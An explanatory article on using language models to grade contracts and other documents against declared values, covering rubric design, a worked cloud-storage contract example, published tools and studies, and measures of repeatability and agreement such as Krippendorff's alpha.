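# Using language models to grade documents against declared values: reliability, calibration and quality control

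## How a language model grades a document against declared values

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues whatever text a user gives it. People use these programs to answer questions, write drafts and grade documents. For grading, a user supplies a document and a standard, and the model returns a mark, usually with reasons. Researchers call this practice "LLM as a judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

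When a language model grades a document against declared values, the grade is meant to show how well the text lives up to a value statement. A value statement is a set of values that a person or organisation has declared in advance, such as fairness between the parties or care for the environment. The document may be a contract, a privacy policy or a company's climate report.

The main attraction of using a language model is that it saves labour. Reading a long contract closely with declared values in mind takes time, and an organisation with hundreds of suppliers has hundreds of contracts. Few examples have been published so far. Experimenters have used models to grade the ethics of privacy policies, academics have used them to score companies' carbon disclosures, and a legal non-profit in London has built tools that assess contracts for their effect on the climate.

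### The steps of a grading

In this invented example, a small charity is about to buy cloud storage, which is space for its files on another company's computers. Its value statement has three items: users should control their own data, the contract should treat both parties even-handedly, and the provider should act responsibly towards the environment. The charity wants a grade from 1 to 5 on each value, with a pass mark of 4, the lowest grade that counts as meeting the value. The contract includes the following three clauses.

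> Clause 4. This agreement renews for twelve months at a time. The Provider will email the Customer 14 days before each renewal.
>
> Clause 9. The Provider may change these terms at any time by posting new terms on its website. Use of the service after that date counts as acceptance.
>
> Clause 11. The Customer may download its files at any time. After the agreement ends, the Provider will delete them within 90 days, except for copies it keeps for its own business purposes.

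The contract's only sentence on the environment is clause 15, in which the provider promises "reasonable efforts" to reduce the energy its data centres use.

A word like "even-handedness" is too vague to grade with, so the charity first turns each value into one or more criteria. A criterion is a question that a reader can answer from the text of the document. For even-handedness, one criterion might be whether either party can change the terms without the other's consent. The charity then describes what earns each grade. A document might earn a 5 if neither party can change the terms alone, a 3 if the provider can but must warn the customer directly and let it leave without charge, and a 1 if the provider can do so without warning and the customer cannot leave. Cases in between earn a 2 or a 4. The criteria and their grade descriptions make up the rubric.

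The charity then assembles a prompt, the text given to the model. It contains the rubric, the whole contract and an instruction to answer with a grade for each value, a short reason and the clause that supports it. The model, the prompt and the settings (one of which controls how random the choice of each next word is) make up the grader. A run is one complete grading of one document.

A model grading the storage contract might give user control of data a 3, because the customer can download files at any time but the provider may keep copies for undefined "business purposes". It might give even-handedness a 2 because the website notice in clause 9 is a warning, but a poor one. Environmental responsibility might also get a 2, because clause 15 contains no figure or date. All three grades fall below the pass mark. The charity decides separately whether a 5 on one value can make up for a 2 on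 another.

The model generates the grade of 3 the same way it generates the words around it, without looking it up or calculating it by a formula. A well-written reason doesn't guarantee that the grade is sound. Readers can immediately check only the clause reference, by opening the contract.

### Facts, rules and values

We can ask three quite different questions about Clause 4. The first is whether the contract renews automatically, which is a factual question, and the answer is yes. A model may miss the clause in a sixty-page contract, but anyone with the contract can check the answer by finding the clause.

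To check whether a contract gives enough notice of renewal, a reader finds the notice period and compares it with the rule, which here sets a minimum of 30 days. This contract gives 14 days, so it fails. People may still disagree about how to apply the rule in edge cases, such as whether the period starts when the provider sends the email or when the customer receives it, but a more careful rule would settle most of these disagreements.

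Whether the renewal term is fair is a value judgment, and the reader can't make it from clause 4 alone. A twelve-month renewal may be reasonable if the price stays fixed, but it looks harsher alongside clause 9, which lets the provider raise the price the day after renewal. The answer also depends on what other customers in this market get and how much the reader values the convenience of uninterrupted storage, so two competent lawyers could read the contract correctly and still disagree.

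A model's record of finding renewal dates almost without error is weak evidence for its verdicts on fairness. A good rubric converts as much of a value as possible into facts and rules, but some judgement usually remains. In the storage contract, clause 11 still requires judgement. A reader who cares most about getting files out would be inclined to give a 4 for user control, while one who worries about the retained copies would give a 3. The charity's pass mark is exactly between those scores.

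Four terms describe what can go right or wrong with such a grade. Repeatability is the agreement between runs when the document, prompt, model and settings stay the same. Reproducibility is the agreement between grades when something changes that should not matter, such as the wording of the prompt or the choice of model. Validity is the degree to which a grade measures what the value statement is about. Calibration means adjusting or interpreting grades using a reference set, a collection of documents that qualified people have already graded, so that a grade means what it appears to mean. A grader that gave the same contract a 3 for user control in a hundred consecutive runs would have perfect repeatability, but the grade would have no validity if the grader gave it only because the contract was short.

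### The Chancery Lane Project's tools

The most complete real example comes from The Chancery Lane Project, a London non-profit that publishes almost 200 contract clauses for cutting carbon emissions, which anyone can copy. It wants contracts to reduce emissions quickly and fairly. Since late 2024 it has built a series of tools that compare contracts with its own clauses or with outside climate standards.

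The first tool, described in the Chancery Lane Project's *Using AI to track open source climate clause adoption* (2025), detects the organisation's own wording, which is a simpler task than grading. The team had no access to real contracts containing that wording, so it took about 9,000 contracts from public filings with the US securities regulator and inserted a climate clause into 60% of them. Some of the clauses came from the organisation's library, and others came from 1,800 imitations written by a language model. The team trained the detector, a statistical program that works from word frequencies, on three quarters of the contracts and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified 97% of sentences and 94% of whole documents. A commercial legal chatbot scored below 50% on the same task.

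Those appear to be the only accuracy figures that the organisation has published for any of these tools, and they concern a factual question, whether a contract contains wording like the organisation's own. In one error, the detector flagged a lease clause requiring a tenant to make reasonable efforts to follow the landlord's energy-saving measures or pay for the extra energy as additional rent. The team counted this as a false alarm because nobody had inserted the clause, but found it encouraging because the clause does concern energy. The detector could not assess whether the clause was good for the climate or the tenant, as grading against a value would require.

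The Chancery Lane Project's *Failing forward* (2025) describes a prototype from that year that came closer to grading. The prototype paired a language model with an embedder, a program that turns text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The team had trained the embedder for climate law. The software classified each sentence of a contract as climate-aligned or not and highlighted the aligned ones. It also gave the whole contract a label, from "None" to "Strong", based on how much climate-aligned content it contained. If a contract fell short of "Strong", the tool suggested clauses from the library and listed the climate risks that each clause could reduce.

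The makers called the accuracy of this first version "patchy" and expected refinement to fix it. They worried more about how people might act on the results. Another team at the organisation, which had been studying how lawyers advise on climate risk, had learned that clients could respond to that advice by pushing liabilities onto the small suppliers least able to bear them. The Chancery Lane Project illustrated the danger with an imaginary British clothing company. The company uploads its supplier contracts, sees that climate provisions are missing and inserts strict obligations without supporting the suppliers who must meet them. Small textile makers in Bangladesh or Vietnam, whose emissions were already low, end up carrying the risk.

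The rewritten contract would presumably have moved towards "Strong", since the label depended on the amount of climate-aligned language, but it would also have become less fair. If the storage contract changed in the same way, its grade for environmental responsibility would rise while its grade for even-handedness fell, and anyone who looked only at the first grade would see an improvement. This is a problem of validity, because it comes from what the label measures. Higher accuracy would not fix it, since every sentence in the clothing company's contract could be labelled correctly and the problem would remain.

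The organisation paused the risk version and redesigned the tool to link each recommended clause to a source of emissions instead of a legal risk. The label still reflected the amount of climate-aligned language. Ten people tried the new version, including practitioners from large international firms and regional consultancies. They praised the visual gauge and the highlighting but wanted clearer links between the flagged text and the recommended clauses. The organisation reported that the tool made a first review about 80 to 90% faster. A trial like this cannot show how often the label is right, and the organisation gave no accuracy figure for either version.

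In April 2026 The Chancery Lane Project opened a platform called TCLP Labs. It announced a tracker of law firms' emissions targets, a "skill" for Anthropic's model Claude (a package of instructions and reference texts), and prototypes that compare contracts with the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets rules for sustainability reports (The Chancery Lane Project, 2026). Unboxed, the company that helped build the prototypes, also lists one that checks contracts against the standards of the Science Based Targets initiative, which validates companies' emissions targets, and one that compares tender documents with a climate ambition. The last of these seems closest to grading a document against declared values.

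*Introducing TCLP Labs* (2026) reports that lawyers, procurement specialists, software vendors and researchers in six countries tried early versions of The Chancery Lane Project's tools between January and March, and that all of them took more readily to a score and a list of gaps than to browsing a library of clauses. But a score alone did not tell them what to do next. They also had to defend their decisions to other people, so they needed to trace each recommendation to a specific standard, clause and piece of reasoning. An in-house lawyer who acts for charities asked for a choice between high, middling and lightweight ambition. The tools offered only the highest, and the organisation conceded that a modest clause in a signed contract is better than an ambitious one that the other side rejects. A contract that earns a 2 against the best clause in the library might deserve a 4 against the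 best that a small charity could negotiate, so somebody has to choose the standard before anyone can interpret the score.

The Claude skill has no scale, so it avoids the choice. Lawve AI, a site that distributes legal skills, lists it as a tool for drafting, adapting and reviewing clauses. For a review, Cohen's *Climate Aligned Contracts* instructs the model to assess how effectively a clause advances decarbonisation, look for gaps, suggest improvements, consider whether the clause is enforceable and practical, and check it against the organisation's method. It sets no grades or pass mark. If a user asks for a mark out of five, the model will give one on a scale it improvises. The Chancery Lane Project's *Climate law meets AI* (2026) counts the skill among the organisation's maintained tools and treats the prototypes as experiments.

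In July The Chancery Lane Project (2026) announced a connector that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude consult its library, compare clauses and benchmark drafts, while leaving legal judgement to people. According to *Find the right clause without leaving ChatGPT or Claude*, the connector is a search tool that retrieves reviewed material and writes no legal text. Any verdict on a user's contract therefore comes from the assistant, and two people using the same contract and library may be relying on different models.

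The Chancery Lane Project published no accuracy or consistency figures with any of these 2026 releases. Its *Beyond legal* describes building tools to "mark our own homework". The organisation had experts, rather than a language model, annotate its library, and it held back the annotations until it could quantify the improvement they made. That work concerns the quality of the library, not the grades that a contract would receive.

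### Rubric scoring of carbon disclosures

In *Chitchat with AI*, Hang, Shen and colleagues (2025) scored companies' answers about business strategy from 2010 to 2020 to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which surveys firms about their emissions. An OpenAI GPT model wrote a rubric for each year from that year's answers, then merged the eleven into a master rubric of five items worth 0 to 4 points each. Under the item on targets, an unquantified goal earns 1 point and a quantified target earns 2. The published rubric has only a placeholder where the descriptions for the fifth item, transparency, should be. The study is related to grading against declared values but isn't an example of it, because the model derived the values from the answers and nobody had declared them beforehand.

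Before they had a rubric, Hang and colleagues tried several models on the answers of one company, Bloomberg. Each model received all the years at once. The models gave different scores to the same answers, but the scores rose over the years in much the same way. When the researchers submitted each year separately, the scores came out completely different and the upward trend disappeared.

The master rubric was their remedy, and they checked it by comparing its ranking of companies with the ranking under each year's own rubric. They used Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The values ran from 0.52 to 0.85, so in the weakest year roughly one pair of companies in four changed order. The agreement is evidence that the master rubric preserved most of the model's earlier ranking, but because the same model produced both sets of scores, it doesn't show whether a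 climate specialist would have ranked the companies that way.

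## From a stated value to a criterion that can be checked

The charity buying cloud storage wants a contract that treats both parties even-handedly. Its trustees can all agree to that because "even-handedly" doesn't specify which terms the contract should contain.

The trustees disagree about clause 4 alone, which provides for twelve-month renewals on 14 days' notice. One trustee writes a rubric about rights, in which a clause earns a 5 if neither party gets a right that the other lacks, and a 1 if one party gets such a right without limits. Clause 4 earns a 5 because the renewal binds both parties for the same twelve months and the only extra duty, sending the email, falls on the provider.

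Another trustee writes a rubric about burdens. A clause scores 5 if it burdens both parties about equally when things go wrong, 3 if the customer bears most of the burden but has at least 30 days to avoid it, and 1 if the customer has no chance to avoid it. Clause 4 scores 2 because an unwanted renewal costs the charity a year's fees and the provider nothing, and 14 days is a short time to find another supplier and move every file.

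A lawyer could defend either rubric, but with the pass mark of 4, the clause passes under one and fails under the other. A language model given only the word "even-handed" has to interpret it, and its interpretation may change from one run to the next.

### Building one criterion

Suppose the trustees settle on burdens, and define a contract as even-handed if neither party can impose a burden that the other has no fair chance to avoid. A model still can't grade with that definition, because "fair chance" is as vague as "even-handed". The trustees therefore look for features that a reader can find in the text. For changes to the contract, these are who may make them, how the other party is told, how far ahead, and whether that party can leave without paying. Under clause 9, only the provider may change the terms, and it does so by posting on its website, with no notice period.

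Some one-sided changes do no harm, such as a change to the terms required by a new data protection law, or extra storage at the same price. The trustees make exceptions for both. The legal exception covers only changes whose content the law dictates, because otherwise a provider could present any price rise as a consequence of some new regulation.

The charity's first, rough scale described only the grades 5, 3 and 1. The trustees now tighten it and fill in the rest.

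| Grade | Can either party change the terms without the other's consent? |
|---|---|
| 5 | Neither party can, apart from the two exceptions. |
| 4 | The provider can change minor matters that the contract lists, such as support hours, after warning the customer directly. |
| 3 | The provider can change any term, but must warn the customer directly at least 30 days ahead and let it leave without charge. |
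| 2 | The provider can change any term, and the customer gets either the direct warning or the free exit. |
| 1 | The provider can change any term, and the customer gets neither. |

The contract contains nothing about whether the charity can leave after a change. Clause 9 earns a 1 if the trustees treat silence as the absence of a right, and a 2 if they assume the general law would let a customer leave. They could also tell the model to withhold the grade and refer the question to a lawyer. Treating silence as absence is simple and puts the burden on the provider, who drafted the contract, but it also rewards long contracts that repeat what the law already guarantees. The best rule may differ between criteria. A storage contract with no clause on energy use has arguably failed the charity's environmental value, whereas the lack of a clause on support hours means very little.

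The trustees decide that a website posting counts as no warning, so clause 9 gets a 1. Under the looser rubric, the model had given it a 2 because it treated the posting as a poor warning. The contract is the same, but the grade fell because the trustees decided two questions they had previously left to the model.

### What graders do with a gap

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when nobody writes the missing rule. The study used 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination, written by five candidates on three questions. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models graded each answer, all using the same question, official grading regulation and model answer. Having a model answer makes this task different from grading a contract, but the relevant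 similarity is that the graders were applying a written standard to a legal text.

The regulation grades whether the candidate's conclusion is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct conclusion earns 0 or 1 out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good". The regulation has no rule for a candidate who reaches the right conclusion without citing the section of the code that decides the case.

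Three candidates did this on a question about the powers of company directors. One discussed the good faith of the other company, which is the substance of the decisive exception, but never cited the section that contains the exception. Examiner A gave the answer a 1, B gave it a 7 and C an 8. They agreed on what the candidate had written, but A thought the missing citation made the reasoning unusable, while B and C thought it was a flaw in good reasoning. On the twelve answers without this problem, A averaged 5.5, against 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C, so harsh marking alone doesn't explain A's score.

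The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance and negative values are worse than chance. The models they studied most closely were Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Answers | Alpha, three examiners | Alpha, three models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The 10 on the other two questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
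| The 5 on company directors | −0.34 | 0.68 |

Where the regulation prescribed the grade, the examiners agreed with each other as well as the models did. The whole difference in agreement came from the question where the regulation had a gap, and mostly from the three answers that the regulation didn't cover. Without those three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues then compared each of the 26 models' scores with the readings of A, B and C. They grouped a model with B and C if it averaged at least 5 on the three disputed answers. Twenty-two models did, including large and small models from many makers. Three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's reading, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 5.5, and no model matched that reading throughout.

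Calling this a majority slightly overstates the result, since it means two examiners out of three, and a different panel might have included more examiners like A. The three closely studied models also often called the reasoning "acceptable", a category between A's choice and that of B and C, so they were closer to the lenient examiners but didn't fully share their view. With only 15 answers, the figures are rough, and the 95% interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The finding that the models agreed with one another on answers that divided qualified people does seem secure. Some of that agreement had little to do with the rubric. When the researchers withheld the regulation from the three models, the models' alpha fell to 0.57, which is still above the alpha for the examiners, who had the regulation.

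A charity that ran its draft rubric through several models would therefore probably miss the gap about leaving after a change, since the models might all settle on the same answer. Two or three trustees grading the same contracts separately would be more likely to find it, because their disagreements would point to the missing rule. An organisation that picks the model that best matches the examiners' average has a related problem, because a model that shared A's reading would score badly and be rejected.

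### Closing a gap can change the value

Someone then has to add wording to the rubric. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested how much rewording could reduce disagreement among model interpreters, using five rules meant to govern the answers of AI models. Small, repeated edits brought disagreement close to zero for all five, and most of the human annotators saw no substantial change of meaning in the chosen versions. But one edit changed a rule that an answer must not "promote and condone" something into a rule that it must "discourage and oppose" it. The revised rule would prohibit an answer that only described the thing, which the original allowed.

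The charity's rubric runs the same risk. "Warn the customer directly at least 30 days ahead" is far easier to check than "give fair warning". But a provider that telephones each customer 25 days ahead and delays the change for anyone who objects would score lower than one that sends an email 30 days ahead that no customer reads.

Criteria can also interfere with each other. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compares how a model judges a rule on its own with how it judges the same rule inside a larger set. It proposes a remedy called RuleForge, in which one model rewrites the rules while another invents awkward cases for them. This reduced the inconsistencies, mostly without creating new ones. For the charity, this means a criterion that worked well alone needs another test when it is added to a prompt with ten others.

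### LEDGER: fixed policy, learned rules

*Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) presents LEDGER, a method that keeps the official policy word for word and adds a separate "decision playbook" of about ten rules for difficult cases. A small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the main tests, applies the policy and the playbook together. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, writes the playbook in advance from the small model's mistakes on a few hundred human-labelled examples.

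The playbook follows the order of the policy's sections. Within each section, the small model checks the exception rules first, and the violation rules only if no exception applies. If no rule fits, it uses the policy text. Each rule has a "do not apply when" condition, like the limit on the charity's legal exception. The model must cite the rule behind each decision.

LEDGER uses the citations to count, for each rule, the mistakes it corrected and the correct decisions it made wrong. A rule stays unchanged in later rounds if at least 80% of the decisions citing it are right, at least 80% of the verdicts it flipped between right and wrong became right, and it doesn't add to the false alarms LEDGER is tracking. LEDGER deletes unused rules and those that do net harm, and the stronger model repairs the rest. This guards against a common fault of correction by example, where a rule written to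 fix one mistake also catches many cases that share the same keywords but were already judged correctly.

#### Results on unfair contract terms

One of the three tests is close to the charity's task. It uses clauses from online terms of service that legal experts had labelled under the European Union's directive on unfair consumer contracts. The policy text sorts them into three groups. "Substantive" unfairness covers limits on the provider's liability and one-sided powers to end or change the service or remove content. "Procedural" unfairness covers terms such as forced arbitration and those that bind anyone who merely uses the service. All other clauses count as compliant.

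The test set contained 350 clauses, of which 179 were lawful. Given only the policy text, the small model classified 75.1% of the clauses correctly. It flagged 95% of the unfair clauses, but it also flagged 74 of the lawful ones, which made up 31% of all the clauses it flagged. These errors were especially common among lawful clauses about liability and the scope of the service, 51% of which it labelled substantively unfair.

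Accuracy rose to 85.7% with an eleven-rule playbook. The rules corrected 46 mistakes and introduced 9. The share of other clauses that the model wrongly called substantively unfair fell from 19.2% to 9.8%. Most of the improvement came from the first draft of the playbook, which reached 83.4%. The round of locking and repair added the rest.

About half of the test clauses were unfair, compared with 10.7% in the collection they came from, so in ordinary contracts a larger share of the clauses the model flags would be lawful. But Badhe and Tiwari chose lawful clauses containing words typical of unfair ones, so the average lawful clause should be easier to classify. The model also only had to label each clause as fair, or as unfair in one of two ways. It never had to choose between a score of 2 and a score of 3, or interpret one clause in light of another.

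The playbook can change how a clause is labelled, as the charity's clause 9 shows. The clause's first sentence lets the provider change the terms on its own, which fits the playbook's rule on substantive unfairness. Its second sentence treats continued use as acceptance, which fits an exception that assigns the procedural label instead. Exceptions override rules, so a model following the playbook would label the clause procedurally unfair. The official policy alone supports the substantive label, because it reserves the procedural label for clauses that are not substantively unfair. LEDGER kept the exception because it matched the experts' labels on the training clauses. The exception changes the policy's effect on a clause like this one without changing the policy's wording, so an organisation using the method would need to read the learned rules as carefully as the policy. Badhe and Tiwari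 also want domain experts to review a playbook before anyone uses it.

The small model cited a rule for 88% of the contract clauses and judged the rest compliant under the policy text alone. A citation is the model's account of its decision and doesn't prove that the rule produced the decision, although Badhe and Tiwari found that editing or removing a rule mostly changed the decisions that had cited it.

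#### Results on social media posts

The other two tests concern hateful and offensive posts, which are further from contracts. On HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 68.6%, and the share of non-hateful posts about protected groups that the model called hateful fell from 40.9% to 16.8%. On Social Bias Frames, which contains more implied prejudice, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 80.0%, but the same false-alarm rate rose from 7.4% to 18.5%, or from two to five of only 27 non-hateful posts about protected groups.

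Only these tests included a plain list of rules without exceptions or limits. On HateXplain the plain list corrected 89 mistakes and introduced 96, so the model did slightly worse than with no rules. A third approach, in which the stronger model rewrote the whole playbook after each round, was almost as accurate as LEDGER, at 68.4%, but raised more false alarms. Putting exceptions before violations therefore seems to help, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the improvement on contract terms.

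### Combining the grades

Suppose the provider rewrites the storage contract, and the new version earns a 5 for user control, a 3 for even-handedness and a 4 for environmental responsibility. With a pass mark of 4, the contract passes if the charity uses the average, (5 + 3 + 4) / 3 = 4.0, but fails if it uses the lowest grade, 3.

The right rule depends on how the charity regards its values, which the contract can't settle. An average lets strong data rights make up for one-sided terms, which is sensible if the charity is willing to trade one value against another. Using the lowest grade sets a minimum for each value that high grades on the others can't offset. An average would hide the harm when a buyer strengthens its climate clauses by pushing the costs onto small suppliers. But if the lowest grade decides, a single doubtful 3 can fail an otherwise excellent contract. A charity could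 also combine the two rules by requiring an average of 4 with no grade below 3, and the rewritten contract would then just pass.

Weights matter as much. If even-handedness counts double, the average becomes (5 + 3 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 3.75 and the contract fails. If user control counts double instead, the average is 4.25. Leaving the weights out is also a choice, though people seldom notice it. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that model graders working from rubrics typically weight every criterion equally, as if a model could judge tone as reliably as length. Giving less weight to criteria that models judge less reliably would be a natural way to correct for this, but in a value statement it would favour whatever is easiest to check, so that a notice period would count for more than fairness.

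The structure of the rubric can also introduce weights. If user control has five criteria that all earn a 5, even-handedness has two that earn a 3, and the environment has one that earns a 4, the average over all eight criteria is 35 / 8, or about 4.4. Averaging within each value first, then across the three values, gives 4.0. Pooling the criteria makes user control count five times as much as the environment, which the trustees may never have intended.

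Even equal weights on equal numbers of criteria don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines rubric scores used to train AI models, which are added or averaged by default. The gap between a grading model's scores for meeting and missing a criterion can be wide for one criterion and narrow for another, even when the model always tells the two cases apart correctly. In the charity's case, if a grader gives anything from 1 to 5 for user control but only 3 or 4 for the environment, user control will account for most of the differences between the contracts' total scores.

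*From Structure to Validity* (2026) suggests that how grades are weighted and combined may matter less than the criteria themselves. It kept the criteria and the judgements on them fixed, varied only the weights and the method of combining them, and found no consistent improvement. This result concerns how well the scores perform across many cases. The method can still decide the outcome for a single contract, which might pass if its grades are averaged but fail if the lowest grade counts.

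If a model is asked only whether a contract meets the charity's values, it will combine them into one judgment, and its written reasons may not show how. It is safer for the model to grade each value separately and for a spreadsheet to apply a rule that the trustees have chosen. The trustees can then see when a contract failed on even-handedness alone, and debate whether that should be enough to fail it overall.

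### Whose values the criteria record

The charity wrote its criteria itself. Researchers have tried at least three other sources: academic theory, labelled examples and the public.

*Value Lens* (de la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025) describes a system for detecting values in text, based on the longer version of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes nineteen basic human values. A language model drafts a description of each value from two of Schwartz's papers, and experts correct the drafts and add examples. One model then looks for the values in a text, and another rates how far the text supports or resists each of them. On 7,600 short texts with known labels, the system found 48% of the values present, but only 25% of the values it reported were there. It did well on concern for nature and badly on personal security.

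Those figures cover finding a value, not rating the support for it. The rating scale would suit contracts poorly because it relies on emphasis, emotional tone and open endorsement, and has a "no values" category for text that is only technical or descriptive. Clause 9, for example, contains no evaluative words, yet it undermines even-handedness more than an angry paragraph would.

*CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) describes an earlier system that starts from examples. People labelled AI answers as upholding, opposing or having nothing to do with a value. A large model extracted general concepts from these answers, such as support for personal choice in decisions that affect a person's life, and a smaller model learned to judge new answers from the concepts and labels. The best version matched the labels for Schwartz's values in 75% of cases, compared with 54% for a large model of that time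 given only a definition. For familiar social risks, such as violence and crime, the figures were much closer, at 88% and 85%. The models are old now, but the comparison still suggests that unusual values need more explanation in a value statement than familiar ones do.

Annotators hired through a vendor, including students of psychology or sociology, produced the labels. Crowd workers' labels for Schwartz's values matched theirs in only 60% of cases. A system that matches the annotators more often than the crowd workers did has learned how that particular group applies the theory. Yao and colleagues also warn that their data, which is mainly in English, may lean towards the concerns of English-speaking regions.

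In *CoVal*, OpenAI researchers Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on what a good AI answer to a sensitive question should do or avoid. Participants rated suggested criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The study concerns chatbot answers, but its way of collecting criteria could also work for documents. The full collection, about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions, retains criteria that contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria include both leaving out moral or religious commentary and giving the relevant Islamic context.

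A second version, CoVal-core, keeps at most four criteria for each question, chosen because they have high average ratings and are compatible. It is much easier to grade with, and it predicted people's preferences on new answers about as well as the full collection. With both versions, people preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. But choosing compatible criteria with high averages removes minority views, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. The full version also favours criteria that many people happened to see, because it multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A suggested criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating that a single participant wrote in.

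Value Lens therefore reflects a few experts' understanding of a psychologist's theory, CLAVE reflects the habits of its annotators, and CoVal reflects the opinions of the people who took part, or the most popular of those opinions. The charity's rubric reflects the views of its trustees. Many of the files stored under the contract are about the people the charity helps, who might care far more than the trustees do about the copies that clause 11 lets the provider keep.

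## Repeatability: whether the same document gets the same grade twice

The rewritten storage contract earned a 3 for even-handedness, but that grade came from a single run. Suppose the charity repeats the grading until it has ten runs, with the same contract, model, prompt and settings each time. The model returns these grades:

> 3, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 3, 4

The contract would have met the pass mark of 4 if the charity had looked only at the third run, but would have fallen two grades short if it had looked only at the fifth.

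### Measuring the spread

Several measures describe how well the runs agree, and they give quite different impressions of the same ten grades.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32 / 10 | 3.2 |
| Share of runs giving the most common grade | 6 of 10 runs gave a 3 | 60% |
| Agreement between pairs of runs | 18 of 45 pairs match | 40% |
| Standard deviation | √(3.6 / 9) | 0.63 |
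| Share of runs reaching the pass mark | 3 of 10 runs gave a 4 | 30% |

Ten runs make 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2). The six 3s form 15 matching pairs, the three 4s form 3, and the single 2 matches nothing. The standard deviation measures how far a grade typically is from the mean, which is 3.2 here. To calculate it, the charity squares each grade's distance from the mean, adds the squares to get 3.6, divides by nine (one less than the number of runs) and takes the square root.

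Many studies use a stricter measure, the share of documents that get the same grade in every run. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), a model scored 11,020 pieces of written feedback three times each. Any two runs gave the same score 87% of the time, but only 80.9% of the pieces got the same score in all three. Almost every difference was a single point.

The strict measure also depends on the number of runs. If a grader departs from its usual answer in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one different answer is 14% with three runs and 64% with twenty. A grader can therefore look steadier in a study with few runs than in one with many.

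The charity cares most about the last row of the table, which depends on the rule for combining grades. Suppose the other two grades stay at 5 and 4 in every run. The contract then passes in three runs of ten if the lowest grade decides, but in nine if the average decides, because 5, 3 and 4 average exactly 4.0 and only the run with a 2 falls below that. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the pass rate on even-handedness precisely, since three passes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

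### Agreement beyond chance

A grader can look consistent merely because the documents are alike. In the invented figures below, the charity grades two groups of five contracts twice, and four of the five contracts in each group get the same grade both times.

| Group | Grades in the two runs | Pairs that match | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied contracts | 1 and 1, 2 and 2, 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 5 and 5 | 80% | 0.77 |
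| Similar contracts | 3 and 3, 3 and 3, 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 3 and 3 | 80% | 0 |

Krippendorff's alpha separates the two cases. Its formula is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

The observed disagreement is 0.2 in both groups, since one pair in five differs. The expected disagreement is the chance that two grades drawn at random from a group's ten are different. In the varied group, 39 of the 45 possible draws give two different grades, or 0.87, so alpha is 1 − 0.2 / 0.87 = 0.77. In the similar group, only 9 of the 45 draws do, which is again 0.2, so alpha is 0, meaning that the two grades for a document matched no more often than grades drawn at random from the group would.

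This version of alpha treats all differences between grades as equally bad. Other versions count a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 3 and 4. If the charity uses a version that squares the gaps, alpha for the varied group rises to 0.95. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of grades.

Alpha is informative only when it is calculated over a range of documents. For the single contract with ten runs, alpha is 0 whatever the mix of grades, because all the variation comes from differences between runs. The intraclass correlation, another common measure, has the same limitation, because it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between documents rather than between runs. The pass rate and the standard deviation are more informative about one borderline contract.

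### Ethics grades for privacy policies

The published test closest to the charity's task is in *Fair balancing?*, a paper by Freiberger and Buchmann for a 2024 workshop on algorithmic fairness. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 grade the ethics of 55 privacy policies from the most popular German web shops. They told the model to choose its own ethical criteria for each policy, describe any problems, grade the policy from 1 to 5 on each criterion, state its assumptions and check its work. They didn't give it a value statement or a rubric.

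The researchers wrote 28 versions of this prompt. One was a baseline, and each of the others added one piece of context, such as a role for the model (an investor, say, or a consumer advocate), an ethical theory or the interests of the user. Each version had two wordings, the second made by translating the first into English and back into German. They ran every wording with three seeds, the numbers that set a model's random choices. That makes 28 × 2 × 3 = 168 combinations for each of the 55 policies, or 9,240 runs. Only the comparison between seeds measures repeatability, because it keeps the policy and wording the same. Each policy and wording has three runs to compare.

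The model produced about 45,000 criteria, or roughly five per run, under 1,116 different names. Many of the rarer names were synonyms of common ones or combined two of them. Transparency, consent and data security came up most often under every version of the prompt, but the model didn't define them the same way each time. Freiberger and Buchmann converted the definitions to numbers and scored their similarity on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning. For the thirty most frequent criteria, definitions of the same criterion had an average similarity of between 0.54 and 0.68. Definitions of *different* criteria within a single run averaged 0.59. If transparency got a 3 in one run and a 2 in the next, the model may therefore have been grading two different things.

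The model's stated assumptions, which included its own role and the ethical framework it was applying, also varied when only the seed changed, with a similarity of just 0.5 to 0.6. Freiberger and Buchmann concluded that the outputs as a whole were fairly stable when the seed changed and less stable when the wording changed, but that the scores varied too much between individual runs to be reliable.

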